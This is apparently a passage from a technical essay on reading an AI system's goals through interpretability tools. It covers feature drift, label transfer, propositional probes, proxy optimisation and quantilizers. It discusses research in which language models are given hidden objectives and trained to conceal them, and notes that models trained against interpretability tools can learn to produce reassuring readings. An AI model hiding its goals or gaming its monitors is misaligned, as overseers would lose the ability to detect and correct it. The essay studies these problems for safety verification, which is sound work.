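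The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their old directions, and they kept rotating slowly afterwards. A probe fitted before this turn would probably be useless after it, even if the model still represented the concept.

These results can't show whether a concept's extension drifted. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature on each text and uses it for every checkpoint, so a feature always responds to the same texts. Only the direction and length of its vector can change between checkpoints.

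In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, starting each one from the weights of the previous one. They followed features by their position in the autoencoder's list, which allows a feature's meaning to change. Some features kept responding to one word, such as "century". Others began as noise and came to respond to a group of related words, and some switched from one meaning to another. These switches may reflect conceptual drift, or the autoencoder may have reused a position in its list for a different feature.

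Xu and colleagues also found that features' directions kept changing after the features had acquired a recognisable meaning, and settled only late in training. A label can therefore stay correct while the feature's direction changes. Neither study rules out the reverse, where the direction stays the same and the meaning drifts. Xu and colleagues judged meanings mainly from the examples that activated a feature most strongly, which might miss a change in a concept's borderline cases.

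Researchers also disagree about how suddenly features form. Xu and colleagues found that they form mostly gradually, and Ge and colleagues found a mixture, while Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in both training time and model size. If such thresholds exist, a list of concepts from a small model may lack some that a larger version has.

A feature can also keep its meaning while the model's reliance on it changes. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured this in three models with about a billion parameters each. They used sentences in which the model had to choose the verb form that agreed with the subject. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb, then compared the sizes of these effects across three checkpoints.

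In Pythia, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its total effect after 1 billion training tokens, 10% after 4 billion and 34% after 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Accuracy on the task was already above 90% after 4 billion tokens and changed little afterwards, so steady accuracy didn't mean the model was still using the same concepts in the same way.

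This measure ignores the sign of each effect, so it would need to be changed before a verifier could use it to track a goal. A feature that helped the correct answer at one checkpoint and hurt it equally at another would score the same at both. Likewise, a concept would look stable even if the system had switched from pursuing it to avoiding it.

### Carrying labels to another model

The evidence that probes and sparse autoencoders still work after fine-tuning is mostly indirect. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mainly adjusted existing abilities, changed the later layers most, and left some directions with the same effect on behaviour. These findings suggest that a probe trained before fine-tuning will often keep working, especially in an early layer, but they don't show how often.

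Fine-tuning may make a probe's threshold wrong even if its direction is still right. Minder and colleagues noticed that Gemma's chat model had larger activations than the base model. Suppose a probe classifies a statement as true when its score is above 2, and fine-tuning makes every activation 20% larger. A statement that used to score 1.8 would score 2.16 and be classified as true. The probe would still rank the statements in the same order, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal the problem.

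Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, propose a way to carry labels over even to a model with a different design. They start with an "atlas", a sparse autoencoder for one model whose features already have labels, and run the same texts through that model and the new one. For each text they record the strongest activation of every feature, which gives a table C for the atlas and a table S for the new model. They then look for the matrix T that minimises

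‖S − CTᵀ‖²

In the version that worked best, T may only rotate or reflect the atlas's features, which preserves the distances between them. To find "chess" in the new model, the researchers take the atlas features with that label and use T to find their closest matches. They estimate that this costs 10 to 100 times less than interpreting each model from scratch.

The atlas came from Gemma 2 2B and was used to label features in several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For chess, the best matches responded to commentary on games and to a description of a chess program. For "dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences", one match responded to a passage about dreams, another to a hallucination caused by tiredness, and a third to someone falling asleep on a plane. These matches are good leads for someone searching a large model, but the concepts are only related, and a verifier who copied the label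 without checking would apply it to three different ones.

### Moved, redrawn or put to another use

Further training can store a machine concept c₁ in a different place, change the cases to which c₁ applies, or change u, the function that turns the system's concepts into its ranking of situations. If c₁ has only moved, its label is still correct, and the verifier needs to refit the probe or find the new direction. If c₁ now applies to different cases, the label may be wrong, and refitting won't help. People sometimes change which cases a concept covers too. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives the example of Pluto, which is no longer a planet although the word "planet" remains. If only u has changed, every label is still correct but the old reading of the goal is wrong, because a system that favoured c₁ may now avoid it.

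A transfer score measures how well an old tool works on a new model, but it doesn't detect all three changes. Suppose a model sorts stones using a layer with three activations. A sparse autoencoder for that layer has two features, "diamond" in direction (1, 0, 0) and "imitation" in direction (0, 1, 0). The original model represents both mined and laboratory-grown diamonds as (1, 0, 0) and glass as (0, 1, 0). Someone then fine-tunes a copy on the catalogue of a jeweller who sells only mined stones, and the copy represents laboratory-grown diamonds as (0, 1, 0).

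The autoencoder can express (0, 1, 0), so it rebuilds every activation perfectly in both models and its reconstruction score is unchanged. But the copy's concept of diamond no longer includes laboratory-grown stones. If the copy's goal was to maximise diamonds and it ran a factory that could make only laboratory-grown stones, someone relying on the old translation would predict that it would make as many as possible, when it would have no reason to make any.

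The reconstruction score would have fallen if fine-tuning had moved "diamond" to (0, 0, 1), a direction the autoencoder lacks. But if "diamond" and "imitation" had swapped directions, reconstruction would still be perfect and both labels would be wrong. So a high reconstruction score doesn't even show that concepts have kept their directions.

Labelled examples are a better test, but if 10 stones in every 1,000 are laboratory-grown, the accuracy of the "diamond" label falls only from 100% to 99%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A random sample of 100 stones also has a 37% chance of containing no laboratory-grown stones. Labelled examples also can't detect a change in u, because a copy that had begun to avoid diamonds might still recognise them perfectly.

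A crosscoder fitted to both models could reveal the redrawn boundary. If it is limited to one feature per stone, it needs a separate feature for laboratory-grown diamonds, with direction (1, 0, 0) in the original and (0, 1, 0) in the copy. Both directions have length 1, so Δ is ½ and the feature would count as shared under the usual classification. To detect the change, the verifier would have to compare the directions as well as their lengths.

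### What to recheck after an update

After each update, a verifier could start by running the old labelled cases through the new model. This takes little human effort, because the labels stay valid as long as people haven't changed their own concepts. If the tool's accuracy falls, refitting it can show whether the concept has only moved, as with the truth probes. If the refitted tool keeps failing on one kind of case, such as laboratory-grown stones, the concept's boundary has probably changed.

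Refitting a sparse autoencoder doesn't have to take much training either. Xu and colleagues started from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder and needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. This works because each step of the model's own training changes its activations only slightly. But small changes add up, so an update made after thousands of those steps needs a full check.

The verifier also needs new cases near the boundaries of the concepts in the goal, especially on subjects that the new training data covered. In the diamond example, a verifier who had seen the jeweller's catalogue would have thought to test laboratory-grown stones, which a random sample could easily miss. If the developer won't disclose the training data, the verifier has to guess where to look. Comparing the two models with a crosscoder can help the verifier find further cases, and it may also reveal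 concepts that need new labels.

Even if every label passes, the verifier has to repeat the interventions that showed how the goal uses each concept, and record whether each effect is positive or negative. All of these checks can become less reliable if developers train the model against the tool that reads it, because the model can learn to produce reassuring readings while keeping what the tool was meant to detect.

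## A model with a planted objective: reading a goal from relations between concepts

Even if every label passes those checks and the verifier has a correct list of the concepts a model uses, the list doesn't show how the model's goal combines them. To test whether anyone can recover that combination, researchers can plant a goal in a model themselves, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. They then held an auditing game in which four teams tried to discover the planted objective.

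### Planting an objective and hiding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, describe its training. It began with documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of answers that advise users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

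Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. One of the invented preferences was strongly against answers admitting that flaws in training affect how models behave, so a model that pursues high scores has a reason not to disclose that objective. Before the Llama model was trained to conceal its objective, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal it. After that training, the model almost never did, even when the questioner already had a description of the objective.

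Sheshadri and colleagues had also kept five of the preferences out of the later training, and the model learned to act on those too. This is good evidence that its goal was more general than a list of trained habits. But they had trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and when they showed it only the better ones, it didn't extend the behaviour to the missing preferences nearly as well. Two models can therefore learn from the same invented study and end up with different goals, one pursuing "whatever reward models prefer" and the other something closer to "these 46 things".

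### What the auditors found

Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in the earlier experiments depended on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to that data. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents may work mainly as an elaborate way to search them.

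Unusual prompts also gave some clues. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. The rate was 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. Even at 1.2%, 100 independent samples would have a 70% chance of including at least one such clue. On the Llama model, though, both methods failed almost completely after the training in concealment.

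People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that investigate another model on their own. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings solved it 42% of the time. The agents also relied on interpretability tools and searching the training data.

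In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put a model's activations into words. They trained the NLA only on generic text and gave the agents no training data to search. The agents with an NLA found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The 2025 agents had a similar success rate of 13%, but they used a different auditor and set-up, so we can't use these rates to judge which tools are better.

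In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations during the reply. Some described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't help the agents win. The NLA mainly helped the agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number they found.

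Agents that could search only the invented documents and other pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with access to all the data expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and spent their time on data from those stages.

The NLA result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which layer to read. They chose one just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer would have seen the biases without the objective behind them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours can vary a lot with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether these results apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

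### Thirty-two goals from one list

A report could also win the game without giving a full reading of the model's goal, by establishing that the model knew its odd behaviours as documented biases of reward models. The NLA could supply the concept of these biases, but the agent could tell that the model was *exploiting* them because it had already seen the odd behaviour involving chocolate.

If we don't know how the model behaves, the concepts "reward model", "prefers" and "answer" fit at least three goals: "give answers that reward models prefer", "expose what reward models prefer" and "avoid what reward models prefer". A developer could train a model for each goal on the same invented study, and every one of them would contain something accurately described as "known reward-model biases". The model trained to expose the biases would warn the user about chocolate, while the one trained to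 avoid them would leave chocolate out, as most ordinary models do.

A feature that Sheshadri and colleagues found in the Llama model has the same ambiguity. It becomes active when the model exploits a bias, for example by recommending a film or writing needless decimal places. It also responds to documents that describe the biases, so it might well be active in a model whose only goal was to expose them. A label based on the original model wouldn't have helped, because there the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects.

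"Alice trusts Bob" and "Bob trusts Alice" contain the same concepts, but a system with the goal of making one true may have no goal concerning the other. A verifier has to identify the concepts and recover at least five other things.

| What the list leaves out | Two goals that fit the list | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills which role | Make Alice trust Bob, or make Bob trust Alice | The system has proof that Bob is honest |
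| Sign | Give the answers that reward models prefer, or avoid them | A user asks for a recipe |
| Quantifier | Satisfy all the preferences of reward models, or only some | A preference comes up that the training left out |
| Condition | Satisfy them always, or only when nobody is checking | The user announces an audit |
| World or belief | Get high scores, or make the developer believe the scores are high | The system can edit the score report |

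With two options in each row, one list of concepts is compatible with 2⁵, or 32, goals. For real goals there are more than two options, because a condition can be almost anything.

The last row is a problem even for the planted objective. Because the study was invented, a model that wants high scores from real reward models is acting on false beliefs when it adds the chocolate. A model that simply wants to do what the study describes would add it too. If both learned that the study was fake, the first should stop and the second would carry on. The auditing game didn't require this distinction.

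### How a model links Alice to Laos

A language model must track who does what to answer ordinary questions, so the missing relations may be in its activations. Researchers call the link between a thing and its properties *binding*. Suppose a model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." A probe for names and another for countries would find all four words, but they wouldn't show who lives where.

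Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that the activation at each of these words is roughly a sum of two parts:

activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b₁

activation at "Laos" = g(Laos) + c₁

The terms f(Alice) and g(Laos) identify the words, while b₁ and c₁ work like matching tags for the first pair. "Bob" and "Peru" have the tags b₂ and c₂. If researchers add b₂ − b₁ to the activation at "Alice" and subtract it from the activation at "Bob", the model answers that Alice lives in Peru.

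Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to read whole propositions. Their model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. They fitted one linear probe each for names, countries, occupations and foods, and each probe either picks a value from its list or reports that none is present. To link a country to a person, they compared activations with the score

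d(s, t) = Zₛᵀ M Zₜ

Zₛ and Zₜ are the activations at two words, and the matrix M keeps only the directions that carry tags. If "Laos" scores 0.9 with "Alice" and 0.1 with "Bob", the method outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

Finding M is the hard part. The researchers first erased the tags by moving b₁ and b₂ to their midpoint, and c₁ and c₂ to theirs. The model then gave the right answer a probability of about 50%, no better than chance. Next they looked for pairs of directions, one for the names and one for the countries, such that pushing the activations along both raised this probability. About 50 directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space were enough to carry the binding.

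### Reading whole propositions

Each test text gave a country, an occupation and a food for each of two people, which makes six propositions. The researchers fitted the probes to simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They counted how often the probes got all six propositions right. They also measured overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the true set and the probes' set divided by the number in either. If the probes get five propositions right and one wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

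As a comparison, they asked the model itself about each person.

| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

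The bottom two rows are the most interesting for a verifier. When told to answer the opposite, the model seldom gave all six facts correctly, and the fine-tuned model got almost every fact wrong. Yet in both cases the activations contained much of what the text had described. That instruction is a mild test, since a model that obeys it isn't hiding anything. The fine-tuned model is closer to the vault, because its developers deliberately made it unreliable on Spanish texts, which an English-speaking user would be unlikely to check. But the probes recovered every fact in only 9% of the Spanish texts.

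In another experiment, the texts stated the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes contradicting stereotypes. The model gave biased answers when asked about them. The probes' readings were also biased, though less so, which suggests that stereotypes can affect how the model links the facts as well as how it answers questions.

The same paper tests how useful a list of concepts is on its own. The researchers kept the probes for single concepts but used a random M. On template sentences, the method still identified the concepts almost perfectly, but it never got all six propositions right, and the overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Assigning every fact to the same person would do equally well, with three propositions right, three wrong and an overlap of 3/9.

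These probes couldn't yet read a goal. They infer the relation from the type of word, so they always treat a country as the place where someone lives. They would have to describe someone who fled Laos as living there or leave the fact out. They also can't express "not". The score d(s, t) is the same in both directions, so it could show that Alice and Bob are linked but not who trusts whom. The two-person texts were a simple case, and when the researchers added a third person, the scores didn't clearly separate that person from the second. The propositions also describe the content of a text, not the model's goals.

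### When the relations are longer or keep changing

An older design can at least express the direction of a relation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) wrote out each candidate fact as a sentence, including relations between two objects, and used a language model to turn the sentence into numbers that a probe could compare with the activations. "The key is in the chest" and "the chest is in the key" are different candidates, so such a probe could in principle tell them apart. But someone has to write the candidates, and the number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of objects. For ten people, there are 90 possible statements of the form "x trusts y", and adding conditions would produce more.

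Newer work suggests that a single kind of tag doesn't fully explain how models bind words together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. The models could find a bound word by its position, but this was reliable only for pairs near the beginning or end of the text. They also used a lexical mechanism, which finds a word through its partner, and a reflexive one, which points directly at the word itself. A probe that reads only positional tags could therefore pass a test on short texts and fail on a long one, even though the model still answered correctly.

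Relations that change are even harder to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts that describe objects in seven boxes and then operations that change what the boxes contain. Probes of Llama 3.1 70B's activations at the last word found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes. So a verifier may not be able to read the model's full representation of a situation in any one place, and the model may assemble the part it needs when a question comes up. If models represent their goals the same way, a verifier would have to combine parts from several positions and layers.

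High probe scores can also be misleading here. If seven boxes hold three objects each, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is correct for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%. A probe for who trusts whom would have the same problem in any group where most people don't trust each other.

A verbalizer avoids some of these limits because it writes sentences, which can express direction, negation and conditions. But Denamganaï found that making one claim in a description false hardly changes how well the description reconstructs the activation. Replacing "give" with "avoid" changes only one word but reverses the goal, so an NLA's sentence is a good source of candidate goals but weak evidence for choosing between them. To determine whether the goal is to give something or avoid it, a verifier could strengthen the concept inside the model and check whether the answers satisfy more or fewer of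 the preferences.

### Five parts at 95 per cent

Suppose a verifier's tools read each of the five things in the table correctly 95% of the time, and errors in one have nothing to do with errors in another. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

So nearly a quarter of the goals would contain at least one mistake, even if the verifier identified every concept correctly. If it also had to identify three concepts, each with 95% reliability, the share of goals without a mistake would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

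Errors in the five parts may not be independent, which could raise or lower the share of readings that are completely right. They often have a common cause, such as an unfamiliar language, the wrong layer or a single confabulated sentence from which the verifier took all five parts. At one extreme, the tools get all five parts wrong in the same 5% of goals and make no other errors, so 95% of the readings are completely right. At the other extreme, the errors never coincide, so each part is wrong in a different 5% of the goals and only 75% of the readings are completely right. This could happen if the tools fail only on unusual wording and each goal has at most one unusually worded part.

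The true figure must therefore lie between 75% and 95%, and assuming the errors are independent gives a result near the bottom of that range. By the same reasoning, if each part is right 99% of the time, which is a demanding standard, the whole is right at least 95% of the time, however the errors are related.

A few errors also cancel out, so a reading of the goal with two wrong parts can still be correct, though this isn't something to rely on. If a tool swaps Alice and Bob and also mistakes "trusts" for "is trusted by", it turns "Alice trusts Bob" into "Bob is trusted by Alice", which means the same thing.

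The propositional probes show how much it matters whether errors occur in the same texts. In the Spanish stories, the probes found the right names in 92% of texts, the right countries in 88%, the right occupations in 74% and the right foods in 58%. If those errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of texts. The method got all six propositions right in 26%, so each of the six links between a person and a fact would have to be right about 95% of the time. But if the errors overlapped as much as possible, all four concepts would be right in 58% of texts, and each link would have to be right only about 87% of the time. The accuracy of the separate parts doesn't show how much the errors overlapped.

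To find out how often whole readings are right, a verifier therefore has to check whole readings on models with planted goals. The auditing game can't provide that rate, because every run concerns the same goal. *AuditBench* goes further by using many models with different hidden behaviours and training. To measure how often goals are read correctly, researchers would need a similar collection in which the planted goals share the same concepts but differ in role, sign, quantifier, condition, or whether they concern the world or someone's beliefs. With 100 such goals, a measured success rate of 77% would still be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

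## What goes wrong when the translation is only approximately right

A verifier can recover every relation in a goal and still get one concept slightly wrong. Suppose it reads a system's goal as "maximise H", where H is a human measure such as the amount of diamond in the world, but the system maximises M, its own version of that measure. M and H agree in nearly every case. The harm depends on where they disagree, because the system tries to bring about whatever outcomes score highest on M, and those outcomes may be too rare to appear in any test set.

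### The largest difference and the average difference

In the reassuring case, M and H never differ by more than d for any plan the system could choose. Let m be the plan that scores highest on M, and h the plan that scores highest on H. Then

H(m) ≥ M(m) − d ≥ M(h) − d ≥ H(h) − 2d

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle one holds because no plan scores higher than m on M. So a system that maximises M loses at most 2d of H. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and d is 1, the loss is at most 2 points. Doubling every M score would not change the system's choices but would make M look very different from H, so the verifier should first put the two on the scales that make d smallest.

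The proof uses only M's errors on two plans, m and h. The system loses at most the amount by which M overrates m plus the amount by which M underrates h. M's accuracy on other plans does not reduce either error.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that limits like d don't fit many realistic cases, because a system's measure can differ from the intended one by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. A verifier is more likely to know the average difference, which gives no such guarantee. Suppose M equals H exactly for 1,999 plans in every 2,000, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the remaining plan scores 101 on M and 0 on H. The average difference is about 0.05 points and the correlation between M and H is 0.997, but d is 101, so the bound allows a loss of 202 points on a 100-point scale.

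If the system picks the plan with the highest M from N random plans, the chance that it picks a bad one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ᴺ.

| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is bad | Average H of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 90 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 96 |
| 100 | 4.9% | 94 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 61 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.7 |

Considering more plans helps at first, because the system finds better ordinary plans. After about 44, the growing risk of including a bad plan outweighs the improvement. A verifier who checks 100 random plans has only a 5% chance of seeing a bad one, but a system that considers 10,000 will almost always choose a bad one. The search makes bad plans nearly 2,000 times as common among the plans it chooses, and this factor is the density ratio in the bound for truth probes. The error bounds for natural latents don't help either, because they are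 also averages, and a yes-or-no concept that is wrong in 1 case in 2,000 has an error of only about 0.006 bits.

Laidlaw and colleagues observed a similar collapse in five simulated tasks. In each, the measure they gave the system correlated with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but a system trained only on that measure earned less true reward than ordinary behaviour did. In a traffic simulation, the measure was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited. The penalty for long commutes was about 25 times that with cars that drove like people.

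Training that minimises average loss has the same weakness. Suppose 1 CoinRun level in 2,000 has the coin away from the wall, and an agent that always runs to the wall loses one point there and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.0005 points, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average could produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training can avoid this by minimising the agent's loss on the levels where that loss is greatest, but the training must be able to generate those levels.

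### Goals that leave something out

M can also lack something that H includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement.

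Suppose the scores start at 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the other two, a total of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four scores at 5. If no score can fall below zero, the system continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, a total of 14.1. Someone who had read its goal as "improve the service" would have seen the scores support that reading until halfway through.

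Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is general. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute its goal omits falls to its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes. These conditions are that people always prefer more of each attribute, that all the attributes draw on shared resources, and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far, and the system must optimise its goal completely.

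The last two conditions are the most doubtful in practice. In the example with a floor of zero, the service loses less than a third of its best possible value. The theorem also covers only omissions. A system that counted all four attributes but gave revenue double weight would end with a total of 18.9, compared with 14.1 for one that ignored two. So a verifier should worry more about whether a machine concept leaves something out than about whether its weights are slightly wrong.

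The paper also describes two remedies. The system could leave everything its goal doesn't mention unchanged, or people could keep revising the goal to cover whatever currently matters most. The first is difficult because nobody has a complete list of what to leave unchanged. The second works only if the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

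### Errors that do no harm

But some errors are harmless. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when this is true, treating M as H plus an error that is independent of H. If H and the error are both normally distributed, and M has a correlation of 0.99 with H, the paper's formula suggests that M stays a useful guide even when the system picks roughly the best plan in 50 billion.

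If the error instead follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, M can become negatively correlated with H among the highest-scoring plans. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, with the same correlation of 0.99, choosing from less than the top 14% of plans can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A verifier who reports only the correlation therefore omits the most important fact about the error, which is how common extreme values are.

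According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), results generally get worse as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. But Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found an exception when they dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In their example, large errors tend to occur where H is low, so selecting for high M drives H towards zero, and does so faster when extreme errors are rarer. It therefore matters which cases the errors affect as well as how large they get.

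The errors in the plan example are harmful because they are large and affect the worst plans. A mistake about a concept's boundary can easily be of this kind, because the system can produce more of whatever it misclassifies. Suppose a system with a budget of 1,000 maximises the number of diamonds but counts one type of imitation as a diamond. A real diamond costs 10 to make and the imitation costs 1. The system will make 1,000 imitations and no diamonds, even if such imitations are only one in a million of the stones that exist today. If the imitation cost 20 instead, the system would make 100 real diamonds, and the mistranslation would do no harm. The concept's accuracy on existing stones is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

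### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If searching too hard causes the damage, a system that searches less should cause less of it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the actions a person might take and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her main guarantee, that the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system picked an action as the person would. This holds because the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any given action.

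This works well in the plan example. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of plans chooses a bad one 0.5% of the time, and its plans have an average H of 94.5. The average gap between M and H rises from 0.05 to 0.5 points, the full tenfold increase that the guarantee allows. But if q were 0.05% instead of 10%, every plan it chose would be bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result for any system that stays close to ordinary behaviour:

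gain in H ≥ (1/r) · [gain in M − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The gains are measured in standard deviations relative to ordinary behaviour, and r is the correlation between M and H under that behaviour. The term χ² measures how far the system departs from ordinary behaviour, and for a quantilizer it equals 1/q − 1. For the top 10% of plans, the formula guarantees an average H of at least 88, which is useful. For the top 1 in 10,000, it guarantees only an average above −125, which is uninformative because H is never below 0.

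In the experiments, penalising this kind of departure led the systems to outperform ordinary behaviour in all five tasks. The penalised system did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in the traffic simulation, but achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement in the pandemic management task.

Quantilizers have weaknesses too, some of which MIRI acknowledges. They depend heavily on which actions count as ordinary. If the bad plan in the example had an H of −1,000,000, picking a plan at random would already lose 500 points on average, and a quantilizer with q at 10% would lose 5,000. Quantilizers also behave poorly over repeated choices, because one that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a person would.

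Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far M can underrate a plan. Without that limit, only imitating people has any guarantee. In three simple games, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised a flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, where the maximiser scored points for leaning forward and fell over.

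The larger problem for a verifier is that a quantilizer has to be built as one. If the system already exists, the verifier has to find out how hard it optimises as well as what it optimises.

### Whether learned concepts are good enough

A more optimistic reply is that a capable system's concepts may be accurate enough that hardly any plan exploits their errors. If only 1 plan in 2 million were bad, a system that considered 10,000 plans would choose a bad one 0.5% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the chance would return to the earlier 99% if the system considered 10 million plans. The danger disappears only if no bad plan outscores the best good ones.

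Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a language model is some evidence against this reply. They trained the model to score highly on a small reward model and judged the results with a larger one. Without a penalty, the score from the larger reward model fell from 16.4 to 9.2, although both reward models had learned from human preferences. The researchers didn't train on the larger one because the language model could exploit that too, given enough optimisation. These reward models are much weaker than today's best systems, whose concepts may hold up better, but we would need to test them under similar pressure to know.

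### Passing a dangerous goal and rejecting a safe one

The verifier can make two kinds of error. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines both relative to a tolerance ε. A system is within tolerance if, from *every* starting state, the value it achieves by the human's standard is at most ε below the best possible. A test's two error rates are the chance that it passes a system outside the tolerance and the chance that it fails one within it.

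It matters both how often the test passes dangerous systems and how often it rejects safe ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 systems have dangerous goals, and each error rate is 10%. The test passes 10 dangerous systems. It also rejects 990 safe ones, or 11 for every dangerous one it catches. Developers who see that many false alarms may stop taking the test seriously, so making it stricter may not improve safety.

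Brown and colleagues found that such tests can be short. In a driving simulation with an artificial human, one test of only six questions classified every system correctly. A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. But the method assumes that the translation is already correct: the human and the robot must describe situations with the same features and may differ only in how they weight them. The researchers call this their biggest assumption. They reply that newer robots can detect when their features don't explain what a person wants, and ask about what is missing. That is reasonable for a robot in training, but a verifier can't rely on the system under examination to report its own missing concepts.

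A fluent label can make either mistake harder to notice. Suppose deploying a system brings a benefit worth 20, and a misread goal would cause a loss of 1,000. Deployment looks sensible to a verifier who is 99% sure of the reading, because the expected loss is 10, but if readings of this kind are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 200. The label "diamond" looks the same in both cases, and a familiar name discourages further checking, as with the "sentiment neuron". A verifier who labels a machine concept "person" also accepts whatever answer that concept implies to questions of value, such as Arbital's question about chimpanzees.

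### A tolerance stated in advance

Before testing, a verifier could commit to a statement such as "If this system chooses among 10,000 plans of the kind we sampled, its choice will score below 90 on H at most 1% of the time." This specifies an acceptable result, a failure rate and a limit on the search. If H is vague, the verifier would need a separate figure for each admissible threshold.

Checking random plans is an impractical way to support this claim. The checks would have to show that fewer than about 1 plan in a million is bad, and doing so with 95% confidence would take about 3 million plans without a failure, each judged by a person. Using M to choose the cases is far more efficient. The verifier draws 10,000 plans, finds the one with the highest M, and asks people to score only that one on H. If 300 independent repetitions produce no failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that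 the failure rate for plans selected this way is below 1%. The computer still has to rank 3 million plans, but people judge only 300.

This method requires the ability to calculate M, but not a translation of it. People must be able to recognise a bad plan, so the method wouldn't work for the guarded vault, where the worst plans look exactly like the best. The sampled plans must also resemble those the system will consider.

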